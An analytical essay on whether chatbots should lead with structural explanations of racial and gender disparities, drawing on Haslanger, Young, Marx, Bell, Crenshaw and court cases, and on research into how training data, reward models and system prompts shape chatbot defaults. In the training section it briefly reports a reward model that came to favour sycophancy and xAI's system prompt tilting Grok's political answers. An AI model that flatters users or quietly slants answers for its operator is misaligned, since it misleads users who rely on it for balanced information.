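# Structural and systemic bias analysis in chatbot answers, and whether it should be the default

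## What a structural explanation is, and how a chatbot comes to have a default

Structural analysis explains differences between groups by the institutions, rules, history and unequal power they live under. Social scientists have long argued about how much it explains. The argument now extends to chatbots because people ask them the same questions. A chatbot runs on a large language model, which is trained on a huge body of writing to continue text and can produce many competent answers to a question such as "Why do Black Americans earn less than white Americans?" Any answer of readable length puts some causes first and leaves others out. People disagree about whether structural causes should come first when the user has not asked for them.

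A structural answer might go like this. Until the 1960s, law and custom kept Black workers out of many occupations, unions and schools, and federal mortgage rules steered housing wealth away from Black neighbourhoods. American schools still get much of their money from local property taxes, and many employers still fill jobs through personal referrals, so old advantages carry over to the next generation.

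An individual answer might go like this. Earnings rise with education, measured skills, experience and hours worked. White Americans more often hold a bachelor's degree, score higher on average on school reading and math tests, and spend less time out of work.

An answer that gives several explanations would mention current discrimination by employers, differences in schooling and skills before people start work, childhood neighbourhoods and family circumstances, and the regions and occupations in which people work. It would add that economists disagree about how much each contributes, and about whether a gap in schooling is an alternative to the structural explanation or is itself a result of structural causes.

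Every statement in all three answers can be true at once, and unequal school funding may even be part of the reason for the gap in degrees. The answers differ in their frame, which is the choice of causes, facts and words that makes one reading of a question stand out. Accuracy alone therefore does not settle which answer a chatbot should give.

### What makes an explanation structural

A structural explanation accounts for an outcome by people's positions in a system of rules, institutions and resources, whereas an individual explanation accounts for it by their choices, skills, beliefs or conduct. *What is a (Social) Structural Explanation?* (Haslanger 2015) illustrates the difference with an example from Alan Garfinkel. An instructor decides before the exam that a class of fifty will get one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs. Mary writes an original and thoughtful final and gets the A, because hers is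 the best final in a class where only one A is available. The quality of her work does not fully explain the grade, since even if several students had written original and thoughtful finals, only one would have received an A.

With three grades and no curve, fifty students could receive any of 3^50 combinations of grades, about 7 × 10^23. The curve allows about 3 × 10^15 of these, each with exactly one A. The students' talent and effort decide which allowed combination occurs, but no amount of either could produce a second A.

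The example suggests that facts about individuals may explain very well who gets the good jobs without explaining why there are so few of them or why the competitors start from such different places. The point is sound, but I would not push the analogy far, because an instructor sets the curve, whereas the number of good jobs can grow when more people have the skills to do them. How much a labour market resembles a curve is an empirical question.

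Haslanger gives two reasons for preferring the structural explanation where a real structure is at work. It holds even if the details change, since somebody would have got the only A no matter who studied hardest, and it identifies a place to intervene. She also separates structures from aggregates, whose members do not constrain one another. In the earnings question, "Black Americans hold fewer degrees on average" describes an aggregate. It becomes part of a structural explanation only when someone adds the rules or resources that produce the difference. Ross (2021), in *What is social structural explanation?*, treats structures such as public policies, economic systems and social hierarchies as causal constraints. On that reading, a structural claim is a causal claim like any other, and evidence can count against it.

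An explanation that cites racism can be individual or structural. If a manager turns down a Black applicant out of prejudice, the explanation is individual because it rests on the conduct of someone involved. If the firm favours relatives of its current staff, the same applicant may lose out even though nobody there is prejudiced, and the explanation is structural. *The Structures of Social Structural Explanation* (2019), a commentary on Haslanger's paper, defines an individualistic explanation more narrowly, as one that appeals only to the object in question and its own properties. Under that definition, the manager's prejudice does not give an individualistic explanation of what happened to the applicant, because it is not a property of the applicant.

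A disparity is a measured difference in outcomes between groups, whatever its cause, so calling the earnings gap a disparity does not imply a particular cause. A structural lens is the habit of looking first for structural explanations, especially those involving race, class or power. A default is what a model does when neither the user nor the business deploying it has asked for anything else.

### Three meanings of "bias"

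People who argue about chatbots use "bias" to mean three different things, and they often cite evidence about one to support a claim about another.

Sometimes they mean that a model treats people differently by group. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) tested six commercial models with descriptions of 50 demographic groups. The models described the groups with more bias when the group label was in the operator's standing instructions than when it was in the user's message.

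Sometimes they mean that a model leans towards one political side. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* gave seven chatbots two political quizzes and found that the mainstream ones still leaned left when they answered. The exception was Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, which had moved right on one quiz. The other quiz classed Grok as an "establishment liberal", which suggests that these quizzes are rough measures of political leaning.

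"Bias" can also mean discrimination or unequal rules in society, which are the subject of an answer and not a property of the model. The dispute over structural analysis is about this sense of the word. It overlaps with the question of political lean because the American left and right disagree about how much discrimination explains. Some readers therefore find an answer partisan when it leads with discrimination, and others when it leaves discrimination out. A 2025 executive order even listed systemic racism among ideological biases.

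Efforts to prevent unequal treatment can also change how a model answers questions about society. Dunivin, Han and Bollenbacher (2026), in *From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation*, argue that when developers measure and suppress group differences in outputs, the safest course for a model is to avoid group identity. When they interviewed several chatbots, versions of Anthropic's Claude 3 at first resisted considering identity and stressed treating each person as a "unique individual". That rule is sensible for assessing job applicants, but it leaves out the groups that the earnings question is about. Interviews are weak evidence of how a model answers in ordinary use, but the mechanism is plausible. Dunivin and colleagues conclude that no default is neutral and that models should reason about identity openly. The lack of a neutral default does not by itself support that recommendation, because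 a default that puts structure first is not neutral either.

### Where a default comes from

A chatbot's default answer to the earnings question develops over several stages, and nobody at an AI company writes it out. Studies differ on which stage matters most.

A chatbot's default begins with the text from which the model learns. For *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled six training sets and sorted the documents by political lean. The great majority had none. Among the rest, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by between 1.7 and 2.6 to one in the general text used in the early stages of training, and by about 4.5 and 6.3 to one in two smaller sets that developers used later. The left-leaning documents featured the rights of racial minorities, while the right-leaning ones featured markets, taxation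 and law enforcement. If that holds widely, much of the political writing about race in a training set may already use a structural frame, though Ceron and colleagues did not measure explanations of disparities. The stances in the documents correlated closely with those of the models, at 0.88 on average, but each correlation rests on only eight policy issues, and none of them proves cause.

Fine-tuning comes next: further training of the finished model on a smaller set of examples to change how it answers. Much of it relies on ratings. As Yang (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, describes the usual method, a model produces several answers to a prompt, a person ranks them, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the rankings. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the standard formula for the probability that a rater prefers A is

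exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

Suppose raters prefer a structure-first answer about earnings to a skills-first answer three times in four. The fitted scores then differ by ln 3, or about 1.1. Training pushes the chatbot towards the higher score rather than towards reproducing the three-to-one split, so a preference held by most raters can become something the chatbot does nearly every time. The direction of that preference is not obvious. Yang tested seven open reward models against American opinion surveys and found that they most closely matched people from the South and people with less formal education, which fits poorly with a simple account of raters pushing models left.

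Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, make the strongest case for fine-tuning as the source of a chatbot's default. They asked seven models, before and after fine-tuning, which of two countries had acted more justifiably. Six of the seven were close to neutral beforehand. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 went from no detectable preference on China to favouring it at odds of about 18 to one. Ceron and colleagues found that OLMo 3, the only model family they could follow through every stage of training, already leaned in its final direction before fine-tuning. These results conflict less than they seem to, because Bladon and Bent accept that an early model may have preferences their forced-choice test does not detect, and results on countries may differ from results on welfare or migration. In both studies, the models' views were generally clearer after fine-tuning than before.

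Developers steer this process with a behaviour specification, a published document about how the model should behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) separates root-level rules from defaults that users or developers can override, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes defaults as the assistant's "best guess" when nobody has stated a preference. Objectivity is one of the defaults that only an explicit instruction can override. Askell and Carlsmith's *Claude's Constitution* asks Anthropic's model to represent several perspectives where empirical or moral consensus is lacking, so someone must judge whether there is consensus on the causes of the earnings gap. Fortune (2026) reports that the model criticises and revises its own answers against this document during training.

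A specification still leaves much of a model's behaviour open. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned Claude's constitution into 329 separately scored behaviours and made the training reward a weighted sum of the scores. They then raised the weight on conservative argument, lowered the weight on liberal argument by the same amount, and trained three open models on the answers that scored highest. The models' answers moved to the right, even on political topics that the researchers had kept out of training, although the constitution's text had not changed. For one of the models, the weights that the researchers first estimated from AI feedback rewarded sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), which the constitution discourages. OpenAI also concedes that training can lag behind its specification or teach behaviour that conflicts with it.

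After training, a model's answers can also be shaped by the system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the user's first message. The developer and the business deploying the model can each write part of it, and Neumann and colleagues point out that users usually see neither part. Anthropic reports that its system prompt "can make a substantial difference" to Claude's answers but isn't foolproof. Anthropic trains Claude to be even-handed and, on Claude.ai, repeats that instruction in the system prompt for every conversation.

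Grok shows that system prompts can change a chatbot's answers, though perhaps not easily on every topic. In July 2025 xAI told the chatbot to assume that some media information is biased, and users noticed a rightward tilt, according to Fortune (2025). The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers to the political right* describes the newspaper's comparison of Grok's answers to 41 political questions over time. By 11 July more than half of the answers had moved right, especially on government and the economy. The Decoder notes that Grok still leaned left on discrimination, so a few lines of instruction may not easily change a model's answer to the earnings question. Brookings attributes Grok's shift mainly to fine-tuning. If that is right, the case is weaker evidence both for the effect of system prompts and for its limits.

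The last influence is the user's wording. Haslanger follows Garfinkel in treating an explanation as an answer to a question with a built-in contrast. "Why do Black Americans earn less than white Americans?" contrasts two groups, while "Why does this electrician earn less than that one?" takes the trade and its pay scales as given and invites an answer about the two people. Cues about the user's opinion also matter. Gaebler and colleagues found that models rated the same text differently depending on whether the user claimed to like or dislike it. So a user who asks how racism holds down Black wages may get a different answer from one who asks why Black workers do not earn more, and neither answer would show the default separately from the effect of the wording.

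### Four policies that people confuse

A developer could adopt any of these policies towards the structural lens:

- Use it when asked. A student who requests a structural account of the earnings gap gets a good one.
- Mention it among others. A user who asks the plain question gets structural causes alongside schooling, skills, family and occupation.
- Lead with it unasked. The same user gets an answer that opens with institutions and history and treats other causes as secondary or as consequences.
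- Exclude it. The same user gets schooling, skills and hours, with nothing about how the differences arose. A stricter version would refuse the student too.

Using the lens on request is compatible with each of the others except that stricter exclusion. Someone can object to a chatbot that leads with structure without wanting one that can't explain it. A model's excellent structural account on request doesn't show what it tells people who ask a question without requesting such an account. Leading with the lens and excluding it both choose causes for a user who hasn't chosen any, so both need a justification.

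The default matters more than what a model can do on request because users have to know that another kind of explanation exists before they can ask for it. The people who most need the missing half of an answer are the least likely to notice that it is missing, whether they have only ever heard about discrimination or only ever heard about effort. Other sources may not fill the gap. Brookings cites research in which people clicked on fewer web links when their search returned an AI-generated summary.

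## What theories of class, race and power add to social explanation

The philosopher Alan Garfinkel devised the example of an exam graded on a curve, in which only one student gets an A. In *Forms of Explanation* (1981), he argued that "Why did this student get the A?" and "Why was there only one A?" are separate questions with separate answers, rather than shallower and deeper versions of the same question.

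Theories of class and race mostly try to explain how outcomes are distributed across a society, rather than why particular people do best. A user who asks a chatbot why Black Americans earn less is asking about a pattern across millions of people, so these theories are relevant to the answer. They are only as good as the causes they identify, and critics have often found people using them to identify who benefits from a pattern instead of what causes it.

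### From the student to the curve

Haslanger extends Garfinkel's point to social positions. "Parent" and "employee" each name a place in a set of relations, and an explanation based on that place applies to whoever occupies it. She compares this to a dog treat inside a ball that rolls down a hill. The ball's path explains where the treat ended up, whether the treat was bacon or beef.

She borrows Fred Dretske's distinction between two kinds of cause. A triggering cause makes something happen when it does, and a structuring cause makes it that thing rather than another. When Clyde stands up as the Queen walks in, her entrance is the triggering cause. The structuring cause is that he is her subject and etiquette requires him to stand, rather than clap or stay seated. Both explanations are true, but many quarrels about disparities treat explanations like these as rivals. "She decided to leave"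 and "there was no childcare she could afford" can both explain the same departure, since the decision may be the trigger and the lack of childcare the reason she decided to leave rather than stay.

Her fullest example is about why women remain economically worse off than men. Larry and Lisa are equally talented, educated and experienced, and have no prejudices about gender roles. They have a baby and can't afford decent childcare. Women in their community earn on average 75% of what men earn. Unless the couple have reason to think they are unusual, it makes sense for Larry to keep working full time and for Lisa to cut back. Larry then gains experience and, with it, more power in the relationship. Employers who see many couples do the same come to expect less commitment from women, and they pay and promote women less as a result. This maintains the pay gap, which gives the next couple the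 same reason to make the same choice.

An individual explanation would cite only Lisa's preference for time with her child, which doesn't explain why so many women with different upbringings and temperaments make the same choice. The employers in the story do practise direct discrimination, which means treating people differently when they appear to the decision-maker to differ only in their group, but they can do this without being hostile to women.

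The story has two weak points. It starts from a pay gap, so it explains how a gap persists better than how one arose. It also implies that when the woman earns more, the man should be the one to cut back. If women who out-earn their husbands usually cut back anyway, pay cannot be the whole explanation, and either expectations about mothers or women's own preferences must explain more of the pattern. Haslanger can account for the expectations, because she counts shared concepts and habits as part of a structure, along with money and materials. But the more a theorist counts as structure, the fewer results could count against a structural explanation.

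### Hardship without a culprit

The political theorist Iris Marion Young asked whether an outcome can be unjust when nobody has behaved badly. In *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice* (2003), she tells the story of Sandy, a white single mother of two, and she returned to it in the posthumous *Responsibility for Justice* (2011). A developer buys Sandy's run-down building to turn it into condominiums. She works as a sales clerk in a suburban mall and already spends more than three hours a day on buses, so she looks for somewhere closer. A letting agent goes out of his way to help her, but apartments near the mall cost too much, and the wait for a housing subsidy is about two years. She uses her savings for a down payment on a car, which lets her consider a one-bedroom flat 45 minutes' drive from work. Then she learns that the landlord wants three months' rent as a deposit, which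 she doesn't have, and she faces homelessness.

Young attributes Sandy's position to the ordinary conduct of renters, buyers, lenders, developers, planners and regulators, most of whom could not trace their own contribution to it. Some of the causes are physical, such as highways and rail lines that earlier planners put in particular places. Sandy also plays a small part. She prefers the suburbs because other people do, and when many people act on that preference, city neighbourhoods lose residents and resources. But she has done nothing wrong: she works steadily, looks after her children and follows the rules. Young also rules out unforeseeable bad luck, because anyone could have predicted that a city with this housing market would leave some people in her position.

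Sandy's case resembles the curved exam. She might have kept the deposit and got the flat if she had budgeted differently, but if decent cheap flats are scarce, another family would then have gone without one. The scarcity explains why some family ends up in trouble, and Sandy's budgeting helps to explain why it is hers.

So far, this is a causal claim. The claim of injustice also needs a premise about what people are owed, and Young acknowledges that some readers will contest it. *State-Mediated Structural Injustice* (Blog of the APA, 2025) retells the story and supplies the premise that nobody in an affluent society should be so insecure in their housing, particularly when others benefit from the practices that made them so. A reader can accept the whole causal story and reject that premise. Chatbots could helpfully separate the two, since calling something a "structural injustice" asserts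 both.

Saying that nobody is to blame may also be hasty. When a zoning board forbids apartment blocks near the mall, identifiable people have voted for that decision. Young lists land-use regulators, and she also mentions the lack of large-scale non-profit housing investment. An economist who blames zoning and a socialist who blames the lack of public building are therefore both explaining Sandy's trouble structurally, though their remedies are nearly opposite. Structural explanation doesn't belong to one political side, although the theories of class and race below have mostly come from the left.

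### Class as ownership and control

Karl Marx treated class as a relation between people, rather than a level of income or status as in everyday talk. In *Capital*, the worker is legally free to accept or refuse any job, but owns no land, tools or machines and so has to work for somebody who does. Employer and worker sign a contract as legal equals, but the employer can usually wait longer for the right worker than the worker can wait for wages, and this difference shapes the terms. A struggling shopkeeper and a well-paid machinist may have the same income and still belong to different classes, because one owns a business and the other depends on an employer for work.

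Most modern employees fit awkwardly into a scheme with two classes. The American sociologist Erik Olin Wright spent much of his career studying those who don't fit. He argued that managers occupy "contradictory" locations because they give orders to workers but can be dismissed by owners. By the time of *Class Counts* (1997), he was sorting people by ownership, authority at work and scarce skills.

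Wright also defined exploitation exactly, by three conditions: one group's welfare depends on another's deprivation, this is because the better-off group keeps the other away from productive resources, and the better-off group gains from the other's labour. If only the first two hold, there is oppression but no exploitation. Settlers who wanted only land, for example, did not need the people living on it, and often killed them. An employer, by contrast, needs the workers to keep working, which gives them some power that they can use by striking.

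Class analysts can explain why the same schooling raises one person's income more than another's. In a 1978 study of American men, Wright found that Black men gained less income than white men from additional education, and that much of this difference disappeared when he compared men in the same class position. Education raised managers' incomes more than workers', and few Black men were managers. Someone comparing only years of schooling would see a racial gap in the income gained from education but could not explain it. Class does not explain why so few Black men became managers, however, so that requires a theory of race, schooling or something else. Some writers on the left nonetheless want to put class first in any discussion of racial disparities.

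Marxists also disagree about what drives the whole system. In an exchange on the legal blog Balkinization (2024), several critics of a historical materialist theory of law said it paid too little attention to class struggle and too much to the development of the productive forces, meaning roughly technology and labour power. If class struggle drives the law, labour law should track the strength of unions and employers. If technology does, countries with similar industries should end up with similar law even when their unions differ. A chatbot that presents one account as "the Marxist explanation" is therefore taking a side in this disagreement.

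### Neutral rules and converging interests

Critical race theory developed in the 1970s and 1980s among American legal scholars who wanted to explain why so much racial inequality had survived the civil rights laws. One of their main ideas, which is older than the theory's name, is that a rule can treat everybody alike today and still pass on the effects of past exclusion.

Courts faced such rules soon after the Civil Rights Act of 1964. In a 1969 case about a Louisiana paper mill, Judge John Minor Wisdom had to reconcile equal opportunity with seniority rights that rested on "yesterday's built-in racial discrimination". The mill had once reserved certain jobs for white workers. After it opened those jobs to everyone, it still filled them by seniority, counting only years spent in the formerly white jobs. A Black worker with twenty years at the mill could lose a promotion to a white worker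 with five. A manager could apply this rule without holding any view about race. Wisdom's court found the practice unlawful.

Experience in the relevant jobs would correctly explain why one individual won the promotion, but the neutral-rule explanation also accounts for why that experience was so unevenly distributed. It implies that the gap in promotions should narrow if the mill counts all years of service, which a court or an economist can check.

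Derrick Bell, a Harvard law professor and a founder of critical race theory, argued more broadly that the interest of Black Americans in equality gets a hearing "only when it converges with the interests of whites". In *Brown v. Board of Education and the Interest-Convergence Dilemma* (1980), he used this thesis to explain why the Supreme Court held segregation itself unconstitutional in 1954, in *Brown v. Board of Education*, and not earlier. Black plaintiffs had challenged segregated schools for a hundred years, starting in Boston around 1850, and courts had at most told officials to make the separate schools equal. Segregation was no more harmful in 1954 than it had been in 1900.

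Bell proposed three interests that had converged by 1954. Ending segregation would help the United States compete with communist countries for the sympathy of newly emerging nations. It would also reassure Black Americans, including veterans who had come home to discrimination and violence, and remove a barrier to industrialising the South. Bell did not deny that some white people acted on principle, but he thought they were too few to bring about the reform. He also expected courts to retreat when remedies threatened the status of middle- and upper-class whites, citing *Milliken v. Bradley* (1974), which limited judges' power to combine a mostly Black city school district with its largely white suburbs.

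Historical work has since supported part of this. Dudziak's *Desegregation as a Cold War Imperative* opens with the brief in *Brown* in which the federal government asked the justices to view racial discrimination in the context of "the present world struggle between freedom and tyranny". The brief establishes that the argument reached the Court, but not that it moved any justice. The actions of individuals could also explain the timing. Chief Justice Fred Vinson died in 1953 while the case was pending, and his successor, Earl Warren, worked for a unanimous ruling.

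Many segregationists regarded the defence of Jim Crow as a Cold War imperative too, as Briker and Driver document in *Brown and Red*. They saw integration as the product of communist-style central government and expected it to sow the discord that Moscow wanted. Briker and Driver think many of them were sincere. If so, what counted as "white interests" in 1954 depended on whose reading of the Cold War prevailed, and Bell's mechanism needs an account of why one reading won.

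It is harder to say what would count against the thesis. Huq asks what Bell meant by an "interest". Bell allowed that racial justice "or its appearance" might sometimes be among the interests that policymakers think important, but if a wish to be just counts as a white interest, every advance for Black Americans automatically confirms the thesis. *The Thirteenth Amendment, Interest Convergence, and the Badges and Incidents of Slavery* (Carter, 2011) gives a weaker version, in which substantive legal gains "seldom occur unless" they match the real or perceived interests of white elites. "Seldom" makes the claim more believable, but "perceived" still leaves some room to stretch what counts as an interest. The thesis becomes testable when someone names the interest in advance and then checks whether reform comes sooner where that interest is stronger. The same test is worth applying to any reform,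 including those that have nothing to do with race.

### The layoffs at General Motors

In January 1974 a recession led General Motors to cut its St. Louis workforce by about a quarter, from 8,561 to 6,378. The company followed its union contract, under which the last people hired were the first to go. It laid off everyone hired after 24 May 1968, including every Black woman at the plant except one janitor.

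The plant's hiring history explains why. According to the Eighth Circuit's *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977), that janitor was the only Black woman the plant employed before 1970. The company kept women off the assembly line almost entirely until May 1970, citing state laws that limited women's hours and barred them from working around moving machinery. It employed some women in the cushion room, where workers made car seats, but none was Black. It hired six Black women in 1970, eleven in 1971, none in 1972 and 137 in 1973. Emma DeGraffenreid, who joined in June 1973, lost her job seven months later. She said that without the company's discrimination she would have applied in 1965, and a 1965 hiring date would have saved her job.

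Emma DeGraffenreid and four other women sued General Motors for discriminating against them as Black women. The trial judge ruled that they could claim race discrimination or sex discrimination "but not a combination of both". He dismissed the sex claim partly because the company had hired women, all of them white, before the Civil Rights Act. He thought the race claim belonged with another lawsuit against the company.

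In *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw (1989) developed the idea of intersectionality from a case against General Motors and two others. Her central claim is that race and sex can combine to produce a disadvantage that neither produces alone. She argued that the law protected Black women only as far as their experience coincided with that of white women or Black men. At General Motors, some jobs were open to Black men and others to white women, but Black women faced barriers to both.

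Comparing outcomes by race and by sex separately can hide discrimination based on the two together. Suppose a firm receives 100 equally qualified applicants from each of four groups and hires 30 white women, 30 Black men, 10 white men and 10 Black women. It has hired 40 women and 40 men, and 40 Black people and 40 white people, so hiring rates are equal by race and by sex. Yet Black women and white men each had a third of the chance that white women had. Crenshaw points out that in real lawsuits, a white man who alleges reverse discrimination is usually complaining about race and sex together, and she knew of no court that had rejected such a claim for combining them.

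Intersectional explanations need more data than explanations by race or sex alone, and people who offer them often have less. Crenshaw's second case, *Moore v. Hughes Helicopter*, illustrates this. The court let the plaintiff use statistics on Black women only. Black women held between 0 and 2.2% of first-level supervisory posts during the years in question, and two promotions would have brought them up to the number the court expected. Crenshaw takes this as evidence of how the law erases Black women's claims. It is also an ordinary problem of small numbers, since each further division of the workforce leaves fewer people in each group and makes a real pattern harder to distinguish from chance.

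DeGraffenreid's appeal changed little for the layoffs. The Eighth Circuit distanced itself from some of the trial judge's reasoning but upheld part of the result on other grounds. The Supreme Court had just ruled, in *Teamsters v. United States*, that the Act protects a genuine seniority system even when it perpetuates discrimination from before the Act. That ruling rejected the approach that Wisdom and other appeals judges had taken. It did not weaken the structural explanation of the layoffs, because a cause is still a cause whether or not it is lawful, or fair to workers who earned their seniority honestly.

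### Who benefits, and why that is not enough

The last-hired, first-fired rule at General Motors benefited white men, who had most of the seniority, but that benefit does not explain why the rule existed. Unions across American industry had fought for seniority rules to stop foremen from playing favourites, and plants with hardly any Black workers had them too.

The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster made this objection to Marxist social science in general during the 1980s. Marx wrote in 1870 that hostility between English and Irish workers was the secret of the capitalists' power in England. Elster objected that in explanations of this kind, the benefit comes after the thing it is supposed to explain. Umbrella makers benefit from rain, for example, but their benefit doesn't cause it. He argued that a benefit explains a practice only if it feeds back to keep the practice going, and that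 the explanation must include how this happens. He thought Marxists usually demonstrated the benefit but only assumed that it had this effect.

G. A. Cohen, who had defended functional explanation in *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978), replied that we can have evidence for such an explanation before we know its mechanism. Naturalists before Darwin had good reason to think that birds had hollow bones because hollow bones helped them fly, even though they could not say how that usefulness produced the bones. Likewise, if a practice reliably appears where it would help the powerful and not where it would not, that is evidence that it exists because it helps them. The reply is fair but limited. Biologists eventually discovered the mechanism, natural selection, but societies have no single equivalent. The pattern can also have a common cause, such as a history that produced both the practice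 and the people who benefit from it.

The better answer is to supply the mechanism, as defenders of class analysis have done in some cases. Marx added that newspapers, pulpits and comic papers kept hostility towards the Irish alive, a claim historians can investigate. In the 1970s, Fred Block and Charles Lindblom explained how governments might favour business without taking instructions from it. When a policy lowers expected profits, some investors hold back, unemployment rises, and the government loses votes. Politicians who want to stay in office learn to avoid such policies.

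Because that account has steps, other people could test it more precisely than a claim like "it serves the powerful". Adam Przeworski and Michael Wallerstein modelled it in 1988 and found that it held only in part. In their model, a tax on what shareholders consumed that exempted what they invested did not discourage investment once it was in place, but investment fell while firms were expecting it. The structural constraint is therefore real but looser than the slogan "capital rules" suggests.

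### Choice inside a structure

Another complaint about structural explanation is that it denies people's agency. If Lisa's position explains why she quit, her own choices may seem to play no part.

Haslanger replies that constraints limit people's options, but people still choose among them. Lisa's decision is rational and her own, just as Clyde is free when he stands for the Queen. Some philosophers object that if people act on their beliefs and desires, a structure can affect them only through those beliefs and desires, so the explanation becomes psychological again. Haslanger answers that many constraints don't work through beliefs or desires. A person can't cook idli, a south Indian steamed cake, if nobody around them sells or owns an idli steamer, whatever they believe or want. Similarly, Sandy couldn't rent the flat without a three-month deposit, even before she knew one was required.

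Haslanger overstates the limits on Lisa's choices. She writes that quitting was Lisa's "only real option", although in Haslanger's own example Lisa could also have gone part time or taken a less demanding job. Most social constraints work like this, by making some choices harder than others. A structural explanation that leaves out the people who made the harder choice omits evidence of how strong the constraint was.

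In a commentary on Haslanger's paper, Thomasson (2016) describes a dilemma in explaining why women leave work. Attributing their departures to free choice alone seems to leave nothing to put right, while attributing them to "society" may be "painfully imprecise" and disrespectful to the women who decided. Thomasson thinks Haslanger escapes this dilemma, but she worries that an account built around rational choices under constraint may miss deeper and more insidious ways in which structures work. Norms can shape what people want as well as what they can get, and in such cases the complaint that structural explanations treat people as puppets has more force.

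Haslanger and the philosopher Alex Madva have debated what the argument about agency means in practice. In a 2015 lecture, Haslanger argued that correcting people's biases cannot be the main way to achieve social justice. Larry and Lisa illustrate why, since their incomes diverge even though they have no prejudice to correct. Madva's *A Plea for Anti-Anti-Individualism* (2016) replied that people have to demand structural reforms, vote for them, administer them and go along with them afterwards, so reformers need to know which changes in individuals make structural change possible and durable.

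School desegregation partly supports both Madva and Haslanger. Courts changed the rules about who attended which school, but Bell lists "white flight", the departure of white families, among the reasons why most Black children were still in racially isolated schools 25 years after *Brown*. As Madva would expect, the new rules did not hold without new attitudes. But the families could escape desegregation only because they could move to other districts, and *Milliken* left the district boundaries largely intact. Haslanger can accept most of what Madva says, since her theory already treats shared attitudes as part of a structure. They still disagree mainly about where to start, and the answer may well differ from one problem to the next.

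### Race as a credential

Some critical race theorists also argued about who was best placed to do this kind of analysis. Richard Delgado argued in 1984 that a small circle of white men dominated legal scholarship on civil rights and mostly cited one another. Mari Matsuda urged lawyers in 1987 to look "to the bottom", to people who had lived under discrimination, for an understanding of law that others lacked. Philosophers make a similar claim under the name of standpoint theory.

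Randall Kennedy, a Black colleague of Bell's at Harvard, challenged these arguments in *Racial Critiques of Legal Academia* (1989). He did not dispute that law schools had a history of racism, but he objected that Bell, Delgado and Matsuda had not proved their claims about the present. To show that scholars ignored good work because its authors were not white, a critic has to identify the work and show that it was better than what they cited instead. A shortage of citations alone could have other explanations. Kennedy also found no single perspective that scholars of colour shared, since they disagreed with one another, as he did with Bell. He argued that crediting an argument because of its author's race relied on a stereotype, even if a flattering one, and that readers should judge the work itself.

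The *Harvard Law Review* printed several replies the next year. Robin Barnes argued that critical race scholarship was distinctive because of its themes and content, which a reader could examine, and not because of its authors' ancestry. Others doubted that the academy's standards of merit were as neutral as Kennedy assumed, given who had set them. That doubt is legitimate, but a critic who raises it still has to identify a standard and show what it misjudges.

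The dispute becomes much less heated once the participants separate finding an explanation from confirming it. The plaintiffs at General Motors knew from experience something that comparing women with men, or Black workers with white workers, would not have revealed, so their lawyers knew where to look. The hiring records then confirmed it, and they would have been equally good evidence if a white man had presented them. A chatbot has no such experience, but it can report what people say about their own lives as evidence. It has no reason to treat anyone's race as settling a causal question for or against them.

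### What a good structural explanation has to supply

"Systemic racism" and "personal choices" are labels for large families of explanations of the earnings gap. Neither is itself an explanation, so a chatbot that stops at either has told the user very little. The cases that hold up best, the paper mill and the General Motors layoffs, have features that such a label lacks.

Theories of class, race and power add a mechanism to social explanation. If structures are causal constraints, as Ross holds, anyone who cites one should be able to say what it prevents or makes harder, and for whom. At the mill, the constraint was a rule about which years of service counted.

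Explanations based on theories of class, race and power rest on a comparison. DeGraffenreid, who was hired in 1973, lost her job but would have kept it if she had been hired in 1965. The comparison also determines what is being explained, because different causes may have started a gap, maintained it and put a particular person at a disadvantage.

Evidence could also have shown these explanations to be wrong. The seniority explanation would have failed if Black women had lost their jobs at the same rate as everyone else. By contrast, no evidence could disprove Bell's thesis in its loosest form.

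Hiring through personal referrals, which people cite as one structural cause of the earnings gap, can be tested in the same way. Employees hear of vacancies and recommend people they know, who are mostly of their own race. Researchers can compare similar jobs that employers advertise openly with those they fill by referral, or compare one firm's hiring before and after it changes its practice. If equally qualified Black applicants do no better when firms advertise, referrals are not holding them back at those firms. An individual explanation needs the same test. Someone who attributes the gap to skills should expect it to close among people with equal skills, and should say what measure of skill would settle the question.

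## The case for making structural analysis the default

A chatbot could be capable of a good structural explanation of the earnings gap and still keep it for users who ask. The argument that it should offer one unasked goes roughly like this:

1. Every answer about a disparity selects some causes and leaves out others.
2. An answer that leaves out institutions favours the institutions that already exist.
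3. People tend to explain outcomes by personal traits.
4. So a chatbot that does not correct for this tendency misleads its users, and it should put structure first.

Philosophers of science, fairness researchers and AI developers each supplied parts of this argument, though most of them were not writing about chatbots' answers. Claims 1 to 3 are each at least partly true, but the conclusion does not follow from them without a further premise. Most of the disagreement is about the candidates for that premise.

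### Every answer selects causes

Dunivin and colleagues argue that no default is neutral because any response a model produces requires choices about what is relevant and which reasons to offer.

One objection is that every explanation selects some causes and leaves out others, usually without harm. Someone who asks why a bridge collapsed wants to hear about the corroded cable, not gravity. The question and the evidence largely determine which causes to mention. If the evidence showed which causes of the earnings gap mattered most, a chatbot could rank them accordingly.

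Sometimes, though, there is no single correct way to divide a gap between its causes, even with perfect data. Suppose pay equals skill multiplied by access to good jobs. Group A scores 10 on both and earns 100. Group B scores 8 on skill and 5 on access, and earns 40. If B first gets A's skills, its pay rises to 50, so skill accounts for 10 of the 60-point gap and access for 50. If B first gets A's access, its pay rises to 80, so access accounts for 40 and skill for 20. Both calculations are correct, and they differ only in which factor is equalised first.

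A chatbot has to choose, but the evidence rules out many of the choices. In the same example, access accounts for most of the gap in either order, so an answer that mainly blamed skill would be wrong.

### Leaving institutions out

An explanation draws attention to things that could have been otherwise, and whatever it omits tends to look fixed. Harding (1993), in *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology*, takes an example from the sociologist Dorothy Smith. Women do most of the work of caring for bodies and the places where people live, which frees men in the ruling groups for abstract work. The better women do this work, the less it looks like work, and some theorists explain it as natural female altruism. An account of men's careers that lists talent and long hours leaves out the women who looked after the children.

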